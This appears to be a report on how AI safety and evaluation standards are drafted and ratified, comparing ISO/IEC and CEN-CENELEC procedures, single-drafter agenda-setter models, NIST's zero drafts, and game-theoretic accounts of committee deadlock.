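# Drafting and ratification procedures for AI safety and evaluation standards

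## How an AI safety standard is written and approved

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements, methods or guidance for people who do the same kind of work in different places. Most cover things like screw threads and bank cards, but for some years committees have also been writing them for artificial intelligence. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, take their definition from two leading international standards bodies, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Under that definition, a document is a standard only if its makers reached consensus on it and a recognised body then approved it. The drafter is the person or group that writes the text put to a decision, and the ratifier is the person or body, usually a different one, whose approval gives the text its standing.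 Standards bodies and governments divide these roles in quite different ways, which affects what the text says and whether one is produced at all.

### What the text contains

A safety standard sets out what a developer or user of an AI system must do to keep its risks down. A clause in one might read, "The provider shall not release a model until an officer outside the development team has confirmed in writing that every severe risk on the register is below its limit." An evaluation standard sets out how to test a system and report the results. A clause in one might read, "The evaluator shall run each task at least ten times with the model's safeguards on and ten times with them off, and shall report both success rates."

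Drafters' small choices of wording matter a good deal. If the evaluation clause left out runs with safeguards off, every model would look safer in its evaluation results, even though the safety requirements hadn't changed. Writing "should" instead of "shall" in the safety clause would turn a requirement into a recommendation.

Roberts and Ziosi list published standards of both types: ISO/IEC 23894:2023, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024, which covers sources of bias in AI systems, statistical measures of bias and ways to treat it. They doubt how far the bias document applies to large language models, since its drafters did not write it for such models. "TS" stands for Technical Specification, a lesser kind of document that a committee can publish while a subject is still developing.

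### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC write their AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. Those that commit to active work are participating members, or P-members, and the others are observers. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) define the procedure. This new edition is the first to give the two organisations a single set of rules, and ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the date it would take effect.

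**Mandate.** A standard starts as a proposal, which may come from a national body, a committee's secretariat or certain outside organisations, among others. Approval requires the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and a "no" without a written reason does not count. At least four P-members must also nominate experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more P-members. The proposer nominates the project leader and must make every effort to supply a first working draft, or at least an outline, so the first text often comes from the proposer.

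**Drafting.** The project leader then works on the draft with the nominated experts until they reach consensus. The committee may also appoint an editor, who must follow the group's instructions. Neither the leader nor the editor has the final say over the text, and both must set aside their national positions.

The draft next goes to the whole committee for comment, for eight weeks by default and 16 at most, and the committee must respond to every comment. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, which interests count as concerned and whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. It must try in good faith to resolve such an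 objection but need not succeed, and the objector can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter.

**Public comment and the first vote.** The agreed draft, now an enquiry draft, goes to all national bodies for 12 weeks. They vote and may attach comments. The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
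- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and others, are against.

Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. When only P-members vote, a draft effectively needs three-quarters in favour, not two-thirds, because negative votes cannot exceed a quarter of all votes counted. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against. The 70% in favour satisfies the two-thirds rule, but if nobody else votes, the draft fails because 30% of the votes are negative. If six observers also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 9 out of 36, exactly a quarter, and the draft passes.

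**Ratification.** If the committee makes no technical changes after the enquiry, the text can go straight to publication. Otherwise it usually returns as a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two conditions. Nobody can make technical changes at this stage, so comments are kept for the next revision, and a national body may not make a yes vote conditional. A failed final draft returns to the committee, which can rework it, publish it as a Technical Specification or cancel the project.

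These ballots and consultations take 38 weeks at their default lengths (12 for the proposal, 8 for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and 6 for the final vote), not counting drafting and revision. A project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months lapses automatically, though its committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. This is slow for a field in which leading models change every few months. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, conclude that ISO and IEC should keep to well-established problems and leave fast-moving technical detail to newer institutions that work alongside them.

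### The European route

Two European bodies, CEN for general standards and CENELEC for electrical ones, follow a similar process, but with a political body involved at the start and at the end. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has since run well behind schedule. Its most important task is to write harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. These are European standards, written at the European Commission's request, that can give those who follow them a legal advantage.

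The mandate is the European Commission's request for standards. For the AI Act, it covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and point out problems early, but they do not draft the standards.

Working groups draft the standards. Under the Internal Regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), the members, which are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees, appoint experts to these groups. The experts serve in a personal capacity, but they should know their country's position so that its standards body does not reject the result later. The group's convenor first judges whether there is consensus, and then the committee's chair does. If agreement fails "despite all efforts", a majority of the committee's members can send the draft forward, with the opposition on record. CEN and CENELEC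 do not circulate working documents outside the cooperating bodies, which limits what outsiders can learn about how a clause got its wording.

The public can comment during the enquiry, which lasts 12 weeks (16 if a member asks in advance). National bodies collect the comments and also vote. The committee decides how to handle each comment, then prepares a final text for the Formal Vote, which lasts eight weeks. The committee can skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive and it accepted no technical changes. During the Formal Vote, only obvious editorial errors can be corrected, although in exceptional cases the Technical Board, which supervises the committees, can allow a limited technical correction to prevent a deficient standard.

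The threshold depends on which organisation leads the item:

- In CEN, at least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting.
- In CENELEC, a simple majority of the votes cast must be in favour, and at least 71% of the weighted votes.

If 12 of 20 members vote for a CEN standard, the 60% in favor meets the threshold for share of members, but the standard still fails the population threshold if the eight opponents represent 36% of the population.

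When the Commission has requested a standard, votes on it are counted twice, once among all members and once among only the "Blue-type" members, which broadly correspond to the national bodies of the European Economic Area. CEN-CENELEC (2023) applied this rule to decisions launched from 10 July 2023, after a change in EU law. If both counts pass, the standard is approved. If only the Blue-type count passes, the standard is still approved, so other members cannot block it, but it binds only the Blue-type members and any others that voted for it. If only the full count passes, the Technical Board discusses the matter, and if it cannot reach consensus, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote.

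### Legal effect

An ISO/IEC standard is not binding by itself. Roberts and Ziosi describe how it can gain force when a government refers to it in legislation, a large customer demands certification, or a country bases its technical rules on it, as the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages. A European standard places more obligation on national bodies, which must adopt it as their own and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it, but companies can still choose to ignore it.

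A harmonised standard is worth following because it carries a *presumption of conformity*. A system built to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The European Union (2012) wrote this principle into its general regulation on standards, and the AI Act relies on it. After CEN or CENELEC publishes a harmonised standard, the Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies from then on. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the legal requirements they cover.

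A harmonised standard becomes a European standard when the members vote for it, and gains legal weight when the Commission cites it. A text can satisfy one body and be of little use to the other. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, had already gone through the full ISO and IEC procedure when the Commission judged that its aims and definitions did not match the quality management that the AI Act demands, and asked for a new standard. The Commission expected the first harmonised standards for the Act in 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, which these standards are meant to support, now apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

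### Three procedures and three tests

Both routes assign the drafting to a *multi-member commission*, a group whose members must agree on the text by consensus or by vote. The alternative is a *single drafter*, which is one person, or one small team under one head, with the final say over the draft. A single drafter may consult hundreds of people, but none of them can hold up the text by refusing to agree.

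*Amendment-only ratification* has no settled meaning. In this report, it means that the ratifier can change the draft but cannot refuse or replace it, and that whatever the ratifier does not amend takes effect. Two similar procedures are more familiar. In accept-or-reject ratification, the ratifier can approve or refuse the whole text but cannot change it, as in the final votes at ISO and CEN. In open amendment, the ratifier can change any part of the draft and can also refuse the whole.

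In a hypothetical example, no re-testing rule exists, and a draft would require developers to re-test their models every three months. Most members of the ratifying body want some re-testing but find three months too strict. Half of these members prefer six months and half prefer twelve, and neither interval can get a majority.

Under accept-or-reject ratification, the members choose between the three-month re-testing rule and no re-testing. Under open amendment, both amendments fail and the members face the same choice, so they may refuse the text and end up with no re-testing. Under amendment-only ratification, both amendments fail and the three-month rule takes effect. The reversion point is the rule that applies if no new text is adopted. In the first two arrangements, it is whatever rule already exists. Amendment-only ratification in effect makes the draft the reversion point, so a divided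 ratifier gets what the drafter wrote. This protects against deadlock but gives the drafter a great deal of power. It also requires a line between amending a text and replacing it, because a ratifier that could strike out every clause could effectively refuse the text.

A commission and a single drafter are ways of drafting a standard, while amendment-only ratification is a way of ratifying one. Either kind of drafter can work with any of the three kinds of ratification, which makes six combinations. ISO and CEN use a commission followed by an accept-or-reject vote. Their enquiry stage makes this vote less rigid by letting national bodies ask for changes before the text is final, but the committee decides whether to make them.

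Three tests serve to compare the combinations:

- **Deadlock:** can the procedure still produce a text when most members want some change but disagree about which?
- **Neutrality:** does the text favour the interests of some of those it affects, and could an outsider tell from published evidence, without trusting the drafter?
- **Legitimacy:** do those bound by the text have reason to accept it even when they dislike its content?

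AI standards and texts with a similar purpose already come from several sources. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can sign to show compliance, but it carries no presumption of conformity. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes voluntary guidance and "zero drafts", early texts that it offers to standards bodies as a starting point. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

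| Body or text | Who drafts | Who ratifies |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts from national bodies, by consensus | National bodies, by accept-or-reject vote |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts whom the members appoint, by consensus | CEN or CENELEC members, by accept-or-reject vote; then the Commission, for legal effect |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts serving as chairs and vice-chairs | The Commission, by endorsement |
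| NIST | Agency staff, after public comment | NIST for its own guidance; for a zero draft, the standards body that takes it up |
| Planned US industry body (Standards Authority for Frontier AI) | Not yet known | Not yet known |

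## What a single drafter can obtain

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed that when voters can refuse a text but not change it, the drafter can often get a result far from what the middle voter wants. How far depends mainly on what happens if the voters refuse.

### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal had local referendums in mind, in which a school superintendent, say, proposes a budget and the residents vote yes or no. They called whoever makes the proposal the *agenda setter*. She is in the same position as a drafter who faces accept-or-reject ratification. The model works like this:

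1. Each voter has an *ideal point*, the level of spending she likes best, and she likes a proposal less the further it moves from that point in either direction.
2. The law fixes the reversion point in advance, so the setter cannot alter it. It might be last year's budget, or no budget at all.
3. Each voter compares the proposal with the reversion point and with nothing else, because nothing else is on the ballot. She votes yes if she likes the proposal at least as much.
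4. The setter knows what all the voters want. From the proposals that enough of them will accept, she picks the one she likes best.

If anyone could make a proposal, competition would push the result towards the ideal point of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side of her as on the other. With a single drafter, the median voter cannot hold out for her ideal point, because only the drafter can propose it and he does not want to.

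Romer and Rosenthal first assumed that the setter wants as much spending as she can get. They then considered a setter who prefers a high but limited level of spending and won't propose more, even if the voters would accept it. The second version suits a drafter of safety standards better, since even a very cautious drafter doesn't want unlimited testing.

### Seven voters and one text

Suppose a body of seven members votes on how strictly developers must test their models, on a scale from 0 (no testing) to 10. The members' ideal points are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the drafter's is 9. Members care only about a text's distance from their ideal point, and they vote yes if the text and the reversion point are equally far from it.

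A voter with ideal point *x* who faces a laxer reversion point *r* will accept anything between *r* and 2*x* − *r*, which is as far above her ideal as *r* is below it. With the reversion point at 2, the voter at 5 accepts texts up to 8, the voter at 4 up to 6, and the voter at 3 up to 4. The voter at 2 already has what she wants, so she refuses any change.

The drafter needs four votes for a simple majority. The voters at 6, 7 and 8 are easy to win, so the voter at 5 is pivotal, meaning her support decides whether the text passes. Her limit is 8, so the drafter proposes 8. If the reversion point is 4 instead, this voter's limit falls to 6, and the drafter gets 6. If it is 0, the limit rises to 10, and the drafter can obtain her ideal of 9.

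| Reversion point | Four of seven votes needed | Five of seven | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | nothing passes |
| 4 | 6 | nothing passes | nothing passes |

In the first column of results, a worse reversion point strengthens the drafter. For each step the reversion point falls from 5 to 1, the adopted text rises one step. At 5 or above, no majority wants a stricter rule, so she can't get one. The same logic applies to a drafter who wants lax rules. If her ideal were 1 and the reversion point were 8, she could get 2.

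The voters may gain very little from the text they approve. When the drafter moves the rule from 2 to 8, the median voter ends up exactly as far from her ideal as before. The seven voters' distances from their ideals total 21 both before and after, whereas a text at 5 would have reduced the total to 12. When the reversion point is 0 and the text is 9, every voter would rather have 8, but they can choose only between 9 and 0. Romer and Rosenthal found the same thing in an example about replacing a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve spending that they would all like to reduce.

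Requiring more votes restrains the drafter because she has to satisfy a voter with a lower limit. With the reversion point at 2, a five-vote rule makes her text two points less strict and brings it closer to the median. Under unanimity, the voter at 2 blocks every proposal, even though the other six all want a stricter rule. A higher threshold therefore protects voters from the drafter but causes more deadlock. This drawback is smallest when everyone dislikes the reversion point, as in the 0 row.

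### Where the reversion point comes from

Oregon's school budgets gave Romer and Rosenthal a possible test of the model. Districts there could raise a certain sum without a vote but needed voters' approval for anything more. Roughly speaking, the sum started from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year. By 1978 it had grown to about 37 times the base, but many districts had a base of zero or close to it. The model predicts that, other things being equal, these districts will spend more than those with a generous base, because their voters face a worse outcome if they vote no. If competition between proposals drove the result, the base would make no difference. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing the statistical test when they published, so the 1978 paper offers only the prediction.

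They also concluded that a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can impose some spending without asking them. In the example with seven voters, the drafter gets 9 when the reversion point is 0. If she could impose a strictness of 4 by herself, 4 would become the reversion point and she could get only 6 from the vote, which six of the seven voters prefer to 9.

In the 1970s Congress considered bills that would make federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Supporters hoped to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen the agencies whenever most members of Congress wanted a programme to continue. An AI standard that expires on a fixed date could create the same problem. A committee might add the expiry date to force a fresh look at the rules, but then have to choose between the next drafter's proposal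 and no standard at all. The drafter has less leverage if the old standard stays in force until a new one passes.

Many questions in AI safety have no rule yet, so the reversion point is already low. A drafter gains from this only if the pivotal voter dislikes having no rule. If the voters with ideal points of 2 to 5 all moved to 0, no text could win a majority against a reversion point of 0.

### Uncertainty and second ballots

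In the model, the drafter knows each voter's limit exactly. A real drafter has to guess, and a wrong guess can leave her with the reversion point. Suppose the reversion point is 2 and the pivotal voter's ideal is equally likely to be 4.5 or 5, so the voter's limit is either 7 or 8. A proposal of 8 has an even chance of failing and leaving the rule at 2, while a proposal of 7 is sure to pass. Most drafters would settle for 7.

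The model also allows only one vote. If the voter at 5 expects a second ballot on a text at 6, she will refuse 8 the first time, because she compares it with the text she expects next. The drafter therefore has a reason to insist that there will be no second draft, but this is hard to believe at ISO, where a failed final draft returns to the committee. Repeated ballots can also help the drafter. If voters treat each ballot as the last, the drafter can ask for too much, see how many refuse, and gradually ask for less. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) covers both uncertain turnout and how a setter can use a sequence of elections.

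### Several questions at once

Real standards settle many questions, and when there are two or more questions, there is usually no median text, meaning one that no other text can beat in a majority vote. Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976) proves that, without such a text, a series of majority votes can lead from any text to any other. The proof assumes that each voter has an ideal point and votes for whichever of two texts is closer to it in straight-line distance.

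In a small example, committee members Ana, Ben and Carla must decide how strict testing should be and how much of the results developers must disclose, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana's ideal is (3, 3), meaning strictness 3 and disclosure 3. Ben's is (7, 3) and Carla's is (5, 7). The committee starts with a compromise draft of (5, 4), and the chair calls votes on three changes, one after another.

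| Text | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Carla's distance | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4), the draft | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | |
| (3, 5) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | Ana and Carla |
| (7, 7) | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Ben and Carla |
| (7, 0) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | Ana and Ben |

Each change wins by two votes to one. The final text requires strict testing but no disclosure, and all three members like it less than the draft they began with. A chair who wanted this result could get it just by choosing the order of the votes and stopping after the third, since a fourth vote between the final text and the original draft would restore the original unanimously.

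She would also need members who don't look ahead. If members know the full list of votes, Carla can see that (7, 7) will lose to (7, 0), so she votes against (7, 7) even though she likes it, and the committee ends at (3, 5). The chair has still moved the text, but much less. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, says the usual view in the literature is that an agenda setter has "near dictatorial influence" over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. The article adds that this view is based on one special type of agenda, and that an agenda setter who can use all the types parliamentary practice allows has more influence, even over strategic voters.

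McKelvey's theorem proves that a path exists, but a chair may not know the members well enough to find it. Standards committees often work through long lists of comments one at a time, so whoever sets the order still has some of this power. The risk is greatest if the drafter also sets the order. A committee can reduce this risk by publishing the order before the first vote and ending with a vote between the amended text and the original.

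### The case for a single drafter

The usual case for a single drafter is that the work goes faster, the text is more coherent, and one person can answer for it.

A single drafter can finish a text without waiting for colleagues to agree, and while a committee argues, the old rule or the lack of one continues to apply. Romer and Rosenthal concede a similar point. They observe that a controlled agenda always produces a decision, while open competition between proposals can cycle without reaching one, and that agenda control, like dictatorship, seems to reduce the effort of deciding. But drafting is only part of the work. Of the 38 weeks of ballots and consultations at ISO and IEC, a single drafter would save at most the eight weeks in which the committee comments on its own draft. Disagreements that she leaves out of the drafting also tend to return at the vote. And the urgency that favours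 a single drafter also makes voters accept a text at 8 when they would have preferred 5.

One argument for a single drafter is coherence, since one author can use each term in one sense and make sure that a requirement in one clause doesn't undo another. A committee that cannot agree whether to require a test monthly or yearly may write "at appropriate intervals", which gives a developer almost no guidance. But a single drafter can write a coherent standard that is wrong, especially in a field where no one person understands both model training and the law. A vague phrase can also accurately record that the members have not agreed. If the only problem is inconsistent wording, an editor who follows the group's instructions can fix it without having the final say.

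The third claim is that everyone knows whom to blame for a bad clause when one person wrote it, whereas commission members can blame one another. Holding a single drafter accountable requires that somebody can remove or overrule her and that outsiders can tell what she was trying to do. Her aims can be hard to infer, as the seven-voter example shows. With the reversion point at 2, she proposes 8 whether her ideal is 8, 9 or 10, so voters can't tell from the text whether she got exactly what she wanted or would have gone further.

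All of this depends on the unstated assumption that the drafter wants roughly what the ratifier wants. If the drafter's ideal is 5, the same as the median voter's, she will propose 5 whether the reversion point is 0, 2 or 4, and it will pass. The voters then gain speed and coherence without being harmed by her power. The further her ideal lies from the median, the more the voters give up for those benefits.

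### Camp David, 1978

The best-known use of a single draft in diplomacy was at Camp David in September 1978, when President Jimmy Carter mediated between Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. *Getting to Yes* (1981), by Roger Fisher and William Ury, calls the method the *one-text procedure*. The mediator listens to both sides, writes a draft that neither has committed to, asks them what is wrong with it, and revises it in response. She does not ask either side to accept the draft until she can improve it no further, and then she asks both for a yes or no. According to Fisher and Ury, the Americans went through about 23 drafts in 13 days before Carter recommended a text, which both sides accepted.

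In the model's terms, this was unanimity between two voters, the rule that lets a drafter obtain the least. The rounds of criticism made unanimity workable. The Americans learned about each party's limits from its objections, whereas the setter in the model knows those limits from the start. Neither leader had to make a concession to the other, since each was only criticising an American paper.

The result supports the claim about speed but only partly supports the claim about coherence. The agreement on Sinai was specific enough to lead to a peace treaty in March 1979. The companion framework for the West Bank and Gaza left the hardest questions to later talks, which produced no agreement on Palestinian self-rule. A one-text procedure collects objections only from participants, and the Palestinians had no delegation at Camp David to criticize the draft.

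The United States, as drafter, had its own interests in the region and could change the consequences of refusal. Carter recalls in his memoir *Keeping Faith* (1982) that when Sadat prepared to leave, he warned Sadat that leaving would end the relationship between their countries, and Sadat stayed. Romer and Rosenthal's setter has to take the reversion point (the outcome if the proposal is rejected) as given, whereas Carter could make it worse.

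### HTML and its two texts

HTML, the language of web pages, comes closer to AI standards, and for several years it had both kinds of drafter at once. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership body that works by consensus, was responsible for it. In 2004 the W3C chose to develop a stricter successor instead of extending HTML. People from the browser makers Apple, Mozilla and Opera disagreed and set up a group called WHATWG to extend HTML themselves. Ian Hickson, who worked at Opera and later at Google, edited the text. Anyone could send him comments, but he decided what went in. A small committee could replace him.

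W3C changed its mind and in 2007 adopted WHATWG's draft as the starting point for its own. The two bodies worked in parallel until 2012, when they split over what a standard should be. W3C wanted a finished, numbered version that its members had agreed on, while WHATWG wanted a text that its editor would keep updating for as long as browsers changed. W3C published HTML5 as a formal recommendation in 2014 and two further versions by the end of 2017. WHATWG kept revising its "living standard", so web developers had two texts that increasingly differed.

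W3C agreed in a memorandum signed with WHATWG on 28 May 2019 to stop publishing its own version of HTML. WHATWG now maintains the only current text, and W3C can review periodic snapshots and endorse them as recommendations. W3C endorsed the first HTML snapshot in January 2021.

Hickson's text prevailed, but he never had the power of an agenda setter. He needed the browser makers to accept his text, and they could ship one feature and ignore the next. When he tried to name a video format that every browser should support, Apple would not ship one candidate, and Mozilla and Opera would not ship the other, so he dropped the requirement in 2009. A committee would have met the same deadlock. His text prevailed largely because it matched what browsers did or what their makers were willing to implement, and a numbered version that differed from the browsers was of little use to anyone.

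The case better supports the claim that one person can be accountable for a text. In 2011 Hickson removed an element that web authors used to mark dates and times. They knew whom to complain to, the chairs of W3C's working group intervened, and the element was soon restored. The episode also shows how easily one editor could delete something that many people relied on. WHATWG later moved away from having a single editor, and by the time of the agreement several editors shared the HTML text under a steering group of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

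Romer and Rosenthal ended their paper by asking whether competition for the setter's position would bring the result back to the outcome the median voter prefers. HTML had such competition for about seven years. It produced a text the browser makers could accept, but they also decided which text counted. People who write web pages or use them with a screen reader had no comparable way to reject a text.

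### NIST's zero drafts

The US standards agency NIST is trying a milder form of the idea on AI. In March 2025 it began its zero drafts pilot project, which aims to make each text as complete as possible before a standards body takes over. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the NIST official who leads the work, gives two reasons. People in the field want standards quickly, and they want a much wider range of experts to contribute than standards committees usually attract. These aims conflict in a committee, because each new member is another person who has to agree. A single drafter avoids the conflict because the people she consults have no veto.

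NIST chose two of the four topics it had first suggested: documentation of AI datasets and models, and testing and evaluation of AI systems. For each, it publishes an outline, collects comments by email and in listening sessions, and then writes and revises a full draft. The agency's team is a single drafter because, although NIST says the drafts reflect what contributors want, it adds that "they ultimately will be NIST proposals".

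The documentation draft is further along. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) published a first full version, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, in July 2026, with templates that developers can fill in to describe a dataset or a model. The templates contain requirements, while the advice on organising the work is only recommended. NIST took comments until 16 September and will send the final version to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the text and SC 42 accepts it as a project, the usual consensus procedure begins.

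Drafting by NIST has shown little gain in speed so far. The first full draft took 16 months, and by autumn 2026 NIST had announced neither a final version nor a submission to INCITS/AI. The draft on evaluation was still an outline when NIST updated its project page at the end of July 2026, although NIST (2025) had asked for comments on that outline by 12 September 2025. NIST plans a general framework for evaluation rather than a focus on particular test methods, so the finished text may not specify how many times to run a test or which safeguards to switch off. Both projects could still save time later if the committees find less to argue about, but nobody can measure that until SC 42 takes up a draft.

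The drafter's influence is clearest in the scope. NIST's original topic included documentation of whole AI systems, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed to cover only datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, urged NIST to give clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July 2026 draft still leaves systems to future work. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practices for systems are less mature, and that they found no principled way to include some components and exclude others.

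That explanation is reasonable, but the draft defines a "model" as only the architecture and the parameters, the numbers that training produces. A filter that blocks dangerous answers before they reach the user falls outside this definition. A developer could therefore complete the model template without describing the filters that make the product safe, or disclosing that it has none.

Trade groups also wanted changes. BSA, which represents software companies, asked for a tiered approach and for protection of proprietary information. The July draft lists such protection among the outcomes a developer may weigh when deciding what to publish. The draft is closer to BSA's request on this point than to the Center for Democracy & Technology's request on systems. Two requests are too few to show that NIST favors industry, especially since it explained the narrower scope and publishes the comments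 it receives.

NIST has much less power over the final standard than the setter in the model. SC 42 can rewrite any clause or decline the project, and ratifiers who can amend a draft don't have to choose between 8 and 2. The agency expects to be "just one voice among many" in SC 42. NIST does keep the advantage of supplying the starting draft. Committee members who want to extend the standard to whole systems will have to write those clauses and win agreement for them, while the clauses on models will already be in the draft.

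NIST also gives up part of what a single drafter is supposed to offer. The July draft lists its two authors, so critics currently know whom to address. But NIST does not expect to maintain the text after handing it to the committee, which will then be responsible for it.

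## Why commissions deadlock, and how often

NIST's documentation draft will go to a committee that has to agree on it, and committees sometimes can't. People call most such failures deadlock, but the causes differ. A *blocking minority* likes the existing rule well enough to vote down any replacement. In a *war of attrition*, both sides prefer either of two new texts to none, but each holds out for its own, hoping the other will give in. Some committees are just slow, which looks much the same from outside, so a late committee such as JTC 21 may not be deadlocked.

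### Blocking minorities

The seven voters in the single-drafter example have ideal points from 2 to 8. If any change requires five votes, a stricter rule needs the support of the five strictest members, whose ideal points run from 4 to 8. It fails if the existing rule is at 4 or above, because the member at 4 would oppose it. A laxer rule needs the five most lenient members, whose ideal points run from 2 to 6, and it fails if the existing rule is at 6 or below. So no existing rule between 4 and 6 can change.

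| Votes needed, out of seven | Smallest group that can block | Existing rules that cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 only |
| 5 | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 to 7 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 to 8 |

If *n* members vote and a change needs *q* votes, no change can pass when the current rule lies between the (*n* − *q* + 1)th lowest ideal point and the *q*th lowest. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) used it to explain why the US Congress leaves in place many laws that most of its members would like to change. Under the one-quarter rule at ISO and IEC, eight of 30 members can block a change.

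A stuck rule isn't always a bad sign. When the rule is at 5, three of the seven members want it stricter and three want it laxer, so a simple majority wouldn't change it either. The drawback of requiring a fifth vote is that when the rule is at 4, four members want it stricter but can't change it.

Deadlock does more harm when opinions move quickly, as they do about AI. Suppose a serious accident raises every member's ideal point by one step, so that the blocked range becomes 5 to 7. A rule at 4 can now change, but only as far as 6, because the fifth vote must come from the member whose ideal is now 5, and that member prefers 4 to anything above 6. A rule at 5 cannot change, although the median member now wants 6.

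The same seven people can still write a first standard. If there is no testing rule, everyone wants one, and five members will accept anything up to 8. A blocking minority is mainly an obstacle to revision, unless several members would rather have no rule. If a committee has no standard and all its members say they want one, something other than a blocking minority must explain why it doesn't produce one.

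### Waiting for the other side to give in

Suppose two companies have each drafted an evaluation standard and built testing tools around it. The company whose draft wins gets *a*. The one that concedes gets *b*, which is less than *a* but more than it would get with no standard. Each company loses *c* for every month they wait. How long will they hold out?

1. A company that concedes now gets *b*.
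2. If it holds out a little longer, it pays for the extra time but gains *a* − *b* if its rival happens to give in.
3. In the symmetric equilibrium these two considerations balance, so each company concedes at a rate of *c*/(*a* − *b*) per month. If its rival conceded faster than that, a company would do better to wait, and if its rival conceded more slowly, it would do better to quit.
4. The dispute ends as soon as either one concedes, which doubles the rate. The expected delay is therefore (*a* − *b*)/2*c*.

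With *a* = 10, *b* = 6 and *c* = 1, the expected delay is two months. Each company has an even chance of getting 10 or 6, an average of 8, but loses an average of 2 by waiting. That leaves an expected 6, the same as giving in on the first day. Tossing a coin that day would have given each company an expected 8.

If the prize for winning rises to 18, the expected delay rises to six months, and about 14% of such disputes last more than a year. The average of 18 and 6 is 12, and subtracting 6 for the wait leaves each company with 6 again, so the longer delay cancels out the whole gain from the larger prize.

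If waiting becomes twice as painful (*c* doubles), the delay halves, so the two companies lose as much in total as before, though others who need a standard get one sooner. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing helps the companies more. Moving one unit from the winner to the loser (*a* = 9, *b* = 7) cuts the expected delay to one month and leaves each company with 7 on average.

In other equilibria, one side never concedes and the other, knowing this, gives in at once. This is quick, but it in effect lets one company write the standard.

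Farrell and Saloner first modelled standards committees this way in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988). They found that a committee is more likely than a market to reach one common standard but takes longer on average. They also found that, in the symmetric case, choosing a standard at random immediately does better than using a committee.

### When waiting selects the better text

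In that model both sides know everything from the start, so the delay achieves nothing. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (working paper 2009, published 2012), Farrell and Simcoe showed how delay could be useful. They assume that each side knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's. If a proposal of quality *q* becomes the standard, its sponsor gets *W* × *q* and the other side gets *L* × *q*, with *W* larger than *L*. Both sides gain from a better standard, but each would like it to be its own.

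The quality of a side's own proposal affects what it gains by winning but not what it gains by conceding, because a side that concedes gets a share of its rival's quality. The sponsor of a weak proposal therefore has less reason to hold out and concedes earlier, so the better proposal wins. Engineers sometimes defend long committee arguments on the ground that the best design wins in the end. They are right in this model, but the design wins because its sponsor waits longer, not because anyone has changed their mind.

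How long this selection takes depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call *vested interest*, *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, or how much more the winner gets (*W*) than the loser (*L*), relative to what the loser gets. With no vested interest, the weaker side gives in immediately. As vested interest grows, the wait gets longer but the selection gets no better.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Farrell and Simcoe's formulas then give the following average quality of the standard, discounted for delay.

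| What the winner gets | Wait until one side concedes | Toss a coin at once | Wait for a time, then toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the loser | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Twice as much | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Three times as much | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

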